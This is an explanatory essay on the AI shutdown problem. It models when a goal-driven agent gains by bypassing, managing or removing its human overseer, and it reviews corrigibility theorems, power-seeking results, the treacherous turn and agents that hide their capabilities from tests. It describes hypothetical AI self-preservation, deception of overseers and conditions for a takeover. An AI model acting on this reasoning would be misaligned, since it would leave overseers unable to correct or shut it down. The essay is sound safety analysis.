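# How an overseer's limited competence affects an AI agent's incentive to remove it

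## The shutdown problem and the parts of an overseer's competence

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI system that pursues a goal competently and still lets people turn it off. A system cannot advance its goal once it is off, so a capable one may have reason to interfere with its off switch or with whoever controls the switch. Most formal work on the problem is about what such a system would gain by interfering. That gain depends partly on the person at the switch, who may judge badly, know too little, rarely step in, or be easy to remove.

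A much-repeated story about a military drone illustrates the problem. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone learned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone found the sites, and a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes said no. According to Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, the drone "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". In this account, its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone began destroying the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

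None of this happened. On 2 June the society announced that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, rated the claim false, and the Air Force denied ever running such a test. It remains unclear who devised the thought experiment, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) had no details of its origin. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it is a useful example because the reasoning is simple enough to work through with numbers. It also isolates the source of the incentive, since the problem arises entirely because the operator sometimes says "no" and the drone gains if the operator cannot.

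### Agents, overseers and expected utility

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal. Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system in much the same way in *AGI-08 Talk*, and added that it made no difference whether engineers built it from neural nets or theorem provers. An agent needs neither malice nor consciousness, a point Clark (2026) also makes in *The Veto Variable*. The *overseer* is the person or system that can stop the agent or veto its action. The *off switch* is any means of doing so, such as a literal button, a power cable or a radio order.

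*Utility* is a number for how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a destroyed missile site is worth 10 points to the drone and the operator vetoes three strikes in ten. If the drone reports a site and waits for the order, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. With no operator it would get 10, so the operator reduces its expected utility by 3 points a site. If using a missile to kill the operator deducts 1 point, the drone gets 9 points by killing the operator, more than the 7 it expects from waiting. A penalty of 50 for killing the operator lowers the 9 to −41. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, and with the same 1-point deduction it again yields 9.

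Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues rejected penalties of this kind, an obvious remedy, in *Corrigibility* (2015), years before the drone story. They argued that a penalty leaves the original incentive in place and leads the agent to search for actions that the definition of the offence doesn't cover. They compared the problem to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody should fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

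Omohundro gave a reason from economics for supposing that an AI system has utilities. An agent whose choices do not fit the expected-utility pattern can be exploited or wastes its resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Clark grants, however, that the usual argument for shutdown resistance does not cover an agent with incomplete preferences, which neither ranks some pairs of outcomes nor counts them as equal.

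An agent can *defer* to its overseer by proposing an action and letting the overseer decide whether it happens. It can *bypass* the overseer by acting without giving them the chance to stop the action, as a drone would if it fired first and reported afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes both options in a small two-player model of a robot and a human. After a bypass, the operator is still there for the next strike. The agent can also *remove* the overseer by permanently ending their ability to intervene, for example by killing or disabling them. Destroying the communications tower amounts to removal if nobody can restore the link, and to a bypass if engineers have it working again by the next strike.

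The agent's remaining option is to *manage* the overseer, making intervention less likely while leaving the overseer in place. The drone, for example, might leave the village beside the launcher out of its report. An agent can do this while obeying every order, so obedience alone is a weak guarantee. *Human Control* (2023) therefore treats obedience and vigilance as separate requirements. The agent must shut down when the human asks, and it must also keep the human able to notice when to ask. An agent with a kinder goal than the drone's could also manage its overseer. Clark argues that a goal of human welfare rules out destroying the people it concerns, but an agent can lower the chance that anyone uses the switch without harming anybody.

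### Why almost any goal makes shutdown a loss

The drone had a violent job, which makes the story look like a special case. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that harmless goals lead to the same place. He expected advanced systems of any design to show certain "drives", self-protection among them, and described these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the short version: if the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. His nine-year-old nephew, he reported, had no trouble following this. The exceptions he allowed were "perverse" goals such as the goal of turning oneself off, which he thought irrelevant to most real systems. (*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI that very goal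 on purpose.)

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the argument from protecting the switch to stopping the person. If the chess robot expects its builder to keep trying to unplug it, guarding the plug works only temporarily, and stopping the builder permanently becomes a subgoal. A utility function that counts only chess games puts no negative weight on murder. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly argued in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. The line people usually quote, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", appears in his slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published.

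In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argues that a machine needs no instinct for self-preservation to avoid its off switch. It would avoid the switch because being switched off would make it fail at its objective, even if it placed no value on survival itself. Russell was answering a common objection, often made by Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, that machines have no such instinct unless someone builds one in. Russell's answer seems correct but incomplete.

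The more serious doubts concern the words "almost any". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals at once, and that respect for human preferences may be among them. Staying on could serve one goal but conflict with another, and nobody can say which would prevail without knowing how much weight each carries. He adds that arguments about existential catastrophe depend on agents resisting shutdown in exactly those situations where continuing would be catastrophic, and a catastrophe would also frustrate many final goals. Another philosopher, Gallow, considered agents with randomly selected desires and concluded, in a passage Clark quotes, that we should not think such an agent's choices more likely than not to promote its own survival.

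Clark replies that no survey of random goals is needed. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, it follows that an earlier shutdown lowers the goal's attainment. For goals of this sort, the argument shows that shutdown causes a loss, but not how large the loss is. Clark concedes that without the size, the argument establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do. An agent with no worthwhile way to make a veto less likely has what Clark calls a regret. Whether the drone attacks the tower depends on how the 3 points compare with what it gives up by using the missile.

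### The 2015 requirements for a corrigible agent

What would a better-behaved agent look like? An agent is *corrigible* if it does not interfere with attempts to correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues asked at least four things of such an agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
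4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

They then tried to write a utility function for the narrower case of an agent with a shutdown button. The function had to make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, but give it no reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Any new agents it built also had to obey the button, and the agent otherwise had to do its normal job. They knew of no function that met all five requirements.

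If an agent values continuing to run more than shutting down, it will act to prevent a press of the shutdown button whenever the reduction in the chance of a press, multiplied by the difference in value, exceeds the value it loses by intervening. For the drone, the expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the loss is 1. If the agent values shutting down more, it has a reason to cause the press, and Soares and colleagues noted that it might do so by behaving harmfully enough to alarm its programmers. One way to avoid both incentives is to set the two values equal, which is the idea behind utility indifference.

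In Thorstad's account, the philosopher Elliott Thornley later reduced the problem to three demands on the agent: shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. Some natural responses to the theorem involve denying one of these assumptions, that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button and not about the tampering itself. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because an agent whose actions are leading to a catastrophe arguably ought to encourage people to shut it down.

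The 2015 model includes little about the programmers besides the probability that they press the button, which the agent's first action affects. Whether they have good reasons for pressing it doesn't affect the agent's calculations.

### Four ways for an overseer to be weak

Real overseers differ in more than how often they press the button. They can be weak in at least four ways, and an overseer weak in one may be strong in the others.

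*Judgement* is the ability to reach the right verdict, by the overseer's own lights, on the facts in front of them. Poor judgement can produce a *wrong veto*, which stops an action that would have been good by those same lights, and it can equally let a bad action through. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, review evidence of both errors: people who trust an automated system too little override accurate outputs, and people who trust it too much fail to notice faulty ones. (They also cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and describe the research overall as mixed.)

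*Information* is what the overseer knows about the situation. An operator with excellent judgement will still approve a strike on a launcher if the camera feed does not show the school bus behind it. This mistake may look just like bad judgement to an observer, but a better camera would prevent it. A better camera would do little for an operator who misreads what is plainly on the screen.

The *intervention chance* is the probability that the overseer stops the agent if the agent leaves them in place. It can be low even when the overseer is wise and knowledgeable. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They also mention stop buttons that do not work. Overseers also differ in their *power to resist* removal. An operator in a bunker with a spare tower is harder to cut off than one in a tent beside the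 runway.

The list overlaps with one from Sterz and colleagues, who argue that for human oversight to reduce risk, the overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power here means the overseer's ability to affect the system. When an agent has an incentive to interfere, it also matters how much the agent can affect the overseer, so resistance needs its own entry in this list.

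A dozing expert and a wide-awake novice are both weak overseers, but they put the drone in quite different positions. In the earlier calculations, 0.3 was the chance that the operator would intervene, and the operator's power to resist was reflected in the 1 point the drone lost by using the missile. The operator's judgement and information didn't affect the results, because the drone scored its points whether or not the operator was right to object.

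### Two kinds of agent

The drone is a *fixed-goal agent*, meaning it takes its goal as settled and treats a stop purely as a loss. Clark explains that "settled" here has to mean that the agent gives an override no weight, either as evidence about what the goal should be or as a correction of its own mistakes in pursuing the goal.

An *assistance agent*, a design Russell sketched in Scientific American, is meant only to realise human values. It starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them by observing human choices. Pressing the off switch is one such choice, so a veto gives the agent information about what its overseer wants.

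Uncertainty about its goal is not enough to make a system an assistance agent. Soares and colleagues describe a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction that is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more. It would run experiments to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The system is uncertain about how to maximise satisfaction, but it takes that goal as given and does not treat the programmers' alarm as evidence that the goal is wrong.

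The same operator can lower one kind of agent's expected score and raise the other's. Suppose the three strikes in ten that the operator vetoes are those that would hit civilians, and the operator values each of these at −20 points. An assistance agent that cannot tell these strikes from the rest would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 point if it acted alone, and 7 if it waited for the order. With the same operator and vetoes, the fixed-goal drone still expects 10 points if it acts alone and 7 if it waits.

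These figures are for an ideal operator, who makes no mistakes and never stops watching. Whether a weaker operator would be in more or less danger depends on which of the four parts of competence is weak and on which kind of agent the operator is watching.

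## An agent with a fixed goal: the chance of being stopped against the chance of success

In the earlier calculations, the drone could kill its operator with no risk of failing. Real attempts to remove an overseer can fail, and people are likely to shut down an agent they catch trying. Including that risk gives a simple condition for when the agent gains by trying. This is a simplified illustration, but it separates the chance that the overseer intervenes from the overseer's power to resist removal, and makes the published theorems easier to compare.

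### When an attempt at removal pays

Suppose an agent with a fixed goal has a single task. It gets utility V if it finishes the task and 0 if it is shut down first. If the agent leaves the overseer alone, the overseer stops it with probability q. Trying to remove the overseer lowers the agent's utility by C and succeeds with probability s. If the attempt succeeds, nobody can stop the agent and it finishes the task. If the attempt fails, people shut the agent down at once.

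Leaving the overseer alone has an expected utility of (1 − q)V, and an attempt has an expected utility of sV − C. The attempt is the better choice when

(s + q − 1)V > C

The agent gains from trying to remove the overseer only if the attempt is more likely to succeed than the overseer is to let the agent finish, by enough to make up for what the agent loses by trying. Soares and colleagues' condition for interfering with a shutdown button has the same form, where s + q − 1 is the reduction in the chance of shutdown.

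| Overseer | q | s | Gain from an attempt, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive and defenceless | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01V |
| Vigilant but defenceless | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5V |
| Vigilant and strong | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.05V |
| Inattentive but strong | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.93V |

The agent could easily remove the inattentive and defenceless overseer but has very little reason to, because this overseer would let it finish 98 times in 100 anyway. An attempt isn't worthwhile if the agent would lose more than a hundredth of the task's value by making it. The vigilant but defenceless overseer is in far more danger, since removing it is worthwhile even if the agent loses nearly half of the task's value in doing so. With the vigilant and strong overseer, the agent finishes only one time in ten if it waits. It would gain a great deal if this overseer were gone, but an attempt to remove it has only one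 chance in twenty of succeeding.

Weakness therefore lowers both the agent's motive for removing the overseer and the difficulty of doing so, and the net effect can go either way. Suppose an overseer has q = 0.6 and s = 0.7, so the agent gains 0.3V by removing them. If illness makes them less attentive and a little easier to overpower, so that q falls to 0.4 and s rises to 0.8, the gain drops to 0.2V and the overseer is safer. For an overseer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the gain starts at 0.1V. If q again falls to 0.4 but s rises to 0.9, the gain triples to 0.3V. Weakness makes the overseer safer only if their attention declines more than their ability to defend themselves.

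Whether a veto is justified makes no difference to this agent, so the overseer's judgement and information affect its incentive only by changing q, the chance that the overseer stops it. An overseer with a broken camera sees nothing to object to, so q is low and the agent has little reason to attack. Training overseers to be more alert, without also making them harder to remove, therefore gives a fixed-goal agent more reason to attack them.

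If s + q is less than 1, a larger V makes an attempt less attractive, and no value of V makes it worthwhile. V measures the difference between carrying on and stopping, so it can be close to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the task may already be complete, or another system may take over.

If nobody notices a failed attempt, the agent is back where it started and the condition becomes sqV > C. Against the vigilant and strong overseer, an attempt then gains 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of V, instead of losing 0.05. An attempt with a small C would be worth making, and probably worth repeating. Strength protects an overseer much better if someone also detects failed attempts and responds to them.

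### Small chances over a long task

How much an intervention chance of 0.02 matters depends on the length of the task. Suppose the overseer has a 1% chance of stopping the agent in each period, independently of what happened before. The agent's chance of getting through 100 periods is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that the overseer stops it at some point is about 63%.

A longer project can give the agent an incentive to remove an overseer it would otherwise leave alone, even if the overseer is just as inattentive as before. If removal succeeds with probability 0.9, the agent's gain from attempting it over one period is 0.9 + 0.01 − 1 = −0.09 of V, so it should leave the overseer alone. Over 100 periods, the gain is 0.9 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.53 of V, slightly more than for the vigilant but defenceless overseer in the table.

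This calculation assumes that the agent gets nothing until the last period. If it instead collects an equal amount in every period it survives, the overseer reduces its expected total by about 37%, from 100 periods' worth to 63. If the agent is also impatient, and values each period's gain at nine-tenths of the previous period's, the loss falls to about 9%, because most of the stops come too late to matter much to it.

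The 1% chances must also be separate risks. If the 1% is instead the chance that the off switch works at all, and an overseer with a working switch would use it in the first period, the risk is still 1% after 100 periods. In Clark's general version of the loss that oversight imposes on such an agent, the loss rises with the overseer's readiness to intervene only if interventions do not become milder as they become more frequent.

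### What the agent has to know

The agent acts on its own estimates of q and s, which may be wrong. If it does not know that anyone can stop it, its estimate of q is effectively zero. The left side of the condition is then (s − 1)V, which is never positive, so the agent has no reason to attack anyone.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing system built by DeepMind, with an imagined agent called Robot. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. Robot knows about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it shuts down depends partly on what Robot wants.

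The agent acts on its beliefs, so if it thinks a dozing operator is alert, it has the same motive to remove the operator as if the operator were alert. Overseers who pretend to be vigilant but lack the strength to resist removal may therefore put themselves in more danger. A convincing show of strength reduces the danger, at least until the agent tests it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small grid environments for learning agents, including one called "absent supervisor" that tests for a related kind of awareness. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. Stepping on a certain tile brings a penalty of 30 points only if the supervisor is there, but the agent is supposed to behave the same way in both cases. The paper's real-world example is diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

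Two later works apply the same test to language-model agents. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that uses the tile while the supervisor is away sees a reward of 47, but its true score, which still includes the penalty, is 17. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the tile as part of a shorter path that tempts the agent when nobody is monitoring. The agent cannot remove the supervisor in this test, so the test measures only whether it plans around supervision. A fixed-goal agent must be able to do that before the condition for removal applies to it.

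### Thornley's three theorems

The condition for removal assumes that the agent prefers finishing to shutdown and that it maximises expected utility. Thornley's theorems show how much of the result still holds under weaker assumptions. The agent is in what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, where it can leave the button alone, with a chance g of a press, try to prevent a press, which lowers the chance to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. The agent gives up nothing by taking any of these actions, and its choice doesn't change what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

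The First Theorem needs six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its current options.
3. It is indifferent to tampering as such.
4. Shifting probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
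6. If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably act on any preference it has about the button. This follows mainly from the last condition, because prevention makes the outcome the agent prefers more likely.

In the terms used above, g is q and f is 1 − s, so the reduction g − f is s + q − 1. Thornley defines prevention as lowering the chance of a press, so an attack on the vigilant and strong overseer, which would raise that chance, doesn't qualify. The First Theorem covers the cases where an attack would lower the chance and the agent gives up nothing by attacking, and then even a tiny reduction is enough.

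The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It assumes the first and fifth conditions again and adds completeness, which rules out gaps in the agent's ranking. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It may have a short run or a long one, finds between zero and five facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. That makes 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long run. The agent can be indifferent about at most six of these pairs, because each short run can tie with only one long run. In the other 30 or more it prefers either the shorter run or the longer one, and so has a reason to influence the button. The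 theorem leaves open which it prefers. (Thornley has explored giving up completeness as a way out, and a later section takes up agents of that kind.)

Thornley's Third Theorem covers cases where tampering with the shutdown button takes time that the agent could spend finding facts. Whether this deters the agent depends on its patience, meaning its willingness to accept less utility now in return for more later. The theorem keeps the assumptions of the Second Theorem and adds that the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. A patient agent that meets these assumptions will give up some utility early on, either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the more utility it will give up.

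In the example, the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it would give up the 50 facts if this let it avoid shutdown and find the 101. A less patient agent would not be very useful, which is why Thornley sees a trade-off between how useful an agent is and how easily people can shut it down.

The example assumes that the agent will certainly be shut down if it does nothing and that the sacrifice will certainly prevent this. With a less predictable overseer, the sacrifice looks much less worthwhile. Suppose the agent gives facts at both steps equal weight, and let V be 101 and C be 50. If the overseer is sure to press the button, the attempt needs a success chance of just under one half to be worthwhile. If the overseer would press it only half the time, the required chance rises to about 99.5%. If the overseer would press it 40% of the time, giving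 up 50 facts is not worthwhile even if success is guaranteed. A more patient agent will give up more facts, but a low chance of intervention still limits how many.

Thornley also considers training the agent to dislike tampering, which would break the third condition of the First Theorem. He worries, much as Soares and colleagues did about penalties, that an agent that has learned not to block the button may still build a decoy. The dislike could also be too weak. It adds to C in the condition for removal, and a large enough V outweighs it whenever s + q is greater than 1.

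### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Thornley's theorems apply equally to agents that want to stay on and agents that want to be off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common agents that want to stay on are. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, which the agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

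"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that "most" reward functions favour avoiding a permanent off state. Here "most" means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles make avoiding the off state the better choice as make it the worse one. Suppose the agent can settle permanently in the off state, a left-hand room or a right-hand room, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Only two of the six orders give the off state the highest reward. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, the off state would be best in one shuffle in a hundred. Similarly, a Pac-Man player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by turning away and only one by carrying on.

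The shutdown result is for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent is the extreme case of Thornley's patient agent. C drops out of its calculations, because a finite one-off cost doesn't change an average taken over unlimited time. The risk of failure still matters, because a failed attempt could leave the agent switched off for good. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in the real world, agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". Whether it is possible depends on the overseer's power to resist.

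Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. They also acknowledge that counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, although designers try to choose good reward functions and some reward functions are much more likely to come up than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that seeking power harms other agents.

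Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move around but never leave, and can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. So either offering agents a Dreamland is an easy fix for shutdown avoidance, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

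He also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, however many rearrangements of those numbers would favour staying on. These seem to be good objections to using the theorem as a forecast. They are weaker against the condition for removal, which assumes a particular goal that the agent can achieve only by continuing to run and does not depend on how common such goals are.

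### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the generality of the motive in a different way. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He gave each complete way the world might go a random value, independent of the others, with the same average and no bias above or below it. In a one-off decision between any two actions, a rational Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, including when the choice is between removing the overseer and leaving them alone.

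This is consistent with the condition for removal, which assumes that the agent values finishing more than shutdown and cares about nothing else except the cost. Gallow's random draws include agents that would like to be switched off and agents that care how an outcome comes about, such as one that would rather fail than kill anybody. Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues for a similar reason. Their agent gets its reward from the states it visits, and Gallow thinks it more realistic to let an agent also care about which action it took. Thornley's third condition, indifference to tampering, rules out one such preference.

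Gallow does find some biases when there are more than two options or several decisions in a row. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, or keep more choices open for later. The first bias can be quite small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of the three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He grants that the bias towards preserving desires may make Sia unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires.

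None of these amounts to a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. The round has a one-in-six chance of killing her, but if she lives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible decisions, so if Sia commits to a whole plan in advance, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Removing people might not keep more choices open either, because other thinking agents tend to create decisions that Sia would not otherwise face. Trying to remove people could also leave a lot to chance, since the outcome may depend on how they respond.

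Gallow also criticises the step from "this would be useful to the agent" to "the agent will pursue it". He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't going to try to become one, given the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. The condition for removal includes c and s for the same reason.

Random desires are a fair test of the claim that almost any goal produces the motive, but they are a poor model of the agents people build. Developers train systems to finish tasks, and a system usually has to be running to do that, so goals like the drone's are more common than Gallow's even odds suggest. But training also pushes systems towards doing what people ask, and Thorstad's second paper is relevant here.

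### What a request to shut down changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues in reply to Thornley that his First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request, while the dangerous case is an agent that refuses to shut down when asked. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but loses that preference and drops it when told to.

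To represent this, he adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to be off. If the agent also cares about respecting people's wishes, tampering after a request is worse than tampering without one, and the agent no longer meets Thornley's third condition.

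Both replies are reasonable, but neither applies to a fixed-goal agent, which learns from the request only that a press has become more likely. The request therefore raises q and makes removal more attractive. Thorstad argues that advanced systems need not be like this, and that anyone who expects them to resist shutdown in a catastrophe has to explain why they would care so little about what people want. Thornley's evidence that perfect alignment is difficult does not show that they would care so little.

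The argument from evidence also depends on the overseer, because a shutdown request is good evidence of danger only if the overseer usually has good reasons for making one. If an operator asks for a shutdown every time a warning light flickers, even an agent that gives great weight to avoiding catastrophe has little reason to change its mind.

Thorstad raises a similar objection to a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which extends the counting argument to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training settles how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. Suppose a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying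 on. By assumption, the two functions are equally likely. When there are many such states, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

The weak point is the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Thorstad compares it to supposing that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might still steal an albino snake because they had never seen one. He argues that current systems learn general features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary theft, but it is less clear how well it applies to shutdown. Thorstad accepts the concern that current training may include too few shutdown requests and suggests that adding more could improve safety.

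Thorstad also thinks that overestimating an agent's motive to resist shutdown can do harm. Some researchers train agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that the agents have no reason to resist. Such an agent can pass up a longer run in which it would have done much more good, and Thorstad argues that developers should find out how strong the resistance is before they accept that loss.

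## The agent's power: waiting, managing the overseer or removing it

In the condition for removal, the agent's chance of success, s, is fixed. But s may rise if the agent becomes more capable while its overseer stays the same. An agent that expects this has a reason to wait, and to behave well in the meantime.

### The shopkeeper and the kill button

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, built a toy model of this situation, based on a Legend of Zelda video game. An agent called L wants hearts and loses a little for every turn without one. A shopkeeper called S wants crystals and owns a machine that makes hearts. When L drops a crystal into a hole beside the shop, S uses the machine to give L a heart in return.

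L would get more hearts by walking to the machine and taking them. Researchers call this wireheading, which means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of earning the reward. To prevent it, S puts a wall of ice around the shop and the machine, and keeps a button that kills L, resets it and deducts a large number of hearts. The map also contains a bow whose arrows can break ice and kill S. L needs the bow to do its job well because some of the crystals are behind ice too, but S may be tempted to press the button as soon as L picks up the bow.

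Without the wall and the button, L can misbehave without touching S. Once both are in place, L can no longer simply walk to the machine, and the only effective way to get the maximum reward is to kill S first. Armstrong concluded that precautions make misbehaviour harder but also worsen its consequences.

The overseer S has no reason to stop the agent L from delivering crystals, so the chance that S intervenes is close to zero while L works honestly and close to one if L goes for the machine. An overseer who never interrupts ordinary work can therefore still be in danger if they would stop the agent from getting something it wants more.

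In the toy world, S could stay in control with a simple rule, such as never letting L bring the bow within range. Armstrong was more worried about worlds with too many options to list, where S cannot tell which of them are dangerous. He gave five conditions for L to take over:

1. L is able to overcome S's control.
2. L knows that it has this ability and how to use it.
3. L wants to use it.
4. S does not know about L's ability, knowledge or desire.
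5. L knows that S does not know, and so will not try to stop it.

Three of the five conditions are about knowledge, so an S that would win an open fight can still lose because it lacks information. The fourth condition seems too strong for a very powerful L, which could win even if S saw the attack coming. S could also prepare for a danger without identifying it, by assuming that L has some ability S hasn't noticed.

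### Why an agent might wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *treacherous turn* for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once people can no longer stop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to the daughters who turned on King Lear as soon as he had given them his kingdom. While people can shut down or modify an AI, it would thwart its own goals by revealing that they conflict with theirs. A weak agent therefore has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, and an overseer can learn little about them from its good behaviour. Better judgement would not help the overseer much, because friendly and hostile agents act the same way while they are weak.

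Waiting makes sense only if the agent's position will improve. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns one unit of reward per period and faces a fixed risk of shutdown in each. The agent can end that risk permanently by accepting a one-off loss, and the attempt always succeeds. It should therefore act at once or never, because delay exposes it to more risk without making the attempt any easier.

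How much reward an agent will give up to remove its overseers depends heavily on its patience. An agent that values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's, and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period, will give up as much as 48.75 periods' worth. At 90% and a 10% risk, it will give up only about 3.7. At 50% and a 50% risk, it will not try to remove them even if the attempt required no other sacrifice, because the attempt uses up a period in which it could have earned reward. In these examples, the agent with the least attentive overseer will give up the most, because it cares most about the future.

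If s is rising, the overseer's attention also affects when the agent acts. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s now and s′ in the next period, a failure ends everything, and the overseer stops the agent in between with probability q. Leaving aside costs and anything the agent earns while it waits, waiting is better when

(1 − q)s′ > s

Suppose an attempt to remove the overseer now would succeed with probability s = 0.5. If the overseer is inattentive (q = 0.02), the agent should wait if it expects s to reach 0.52. If the overseer is vigilant (q = 0.4), the agent should wait only if it expects s to rise above 0.83. A vigilant overseer gives the agent more reason to attack, but also more reason to attack early, when the attempt is more likely to fail. The condition for removal leaves out this second effect, which is a benefit of vigilance.

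Saklakov argues that if an agent would lose nothing by attacking, peace is unstable, because people who understand its incentives will shut it down first. That gives a capable agent a reason to look less capable. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it. In the model, all highly capable AIs hide their ability if such AIs are not too common and they lose less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance that tests miss the deception. Even well-meaning AIs that value continuing do this, so hiding is not evidence of bad goals. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone, because that rule makes the tests uninformative.

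AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that an AI would get this far. According to LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, he argued in 2016 that it would be much easier for a system with limited resources to acquire human values than to fake them. He expected a "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it is competent at deception. If he is right, overseers will see clumsy failures first and have time to respond.

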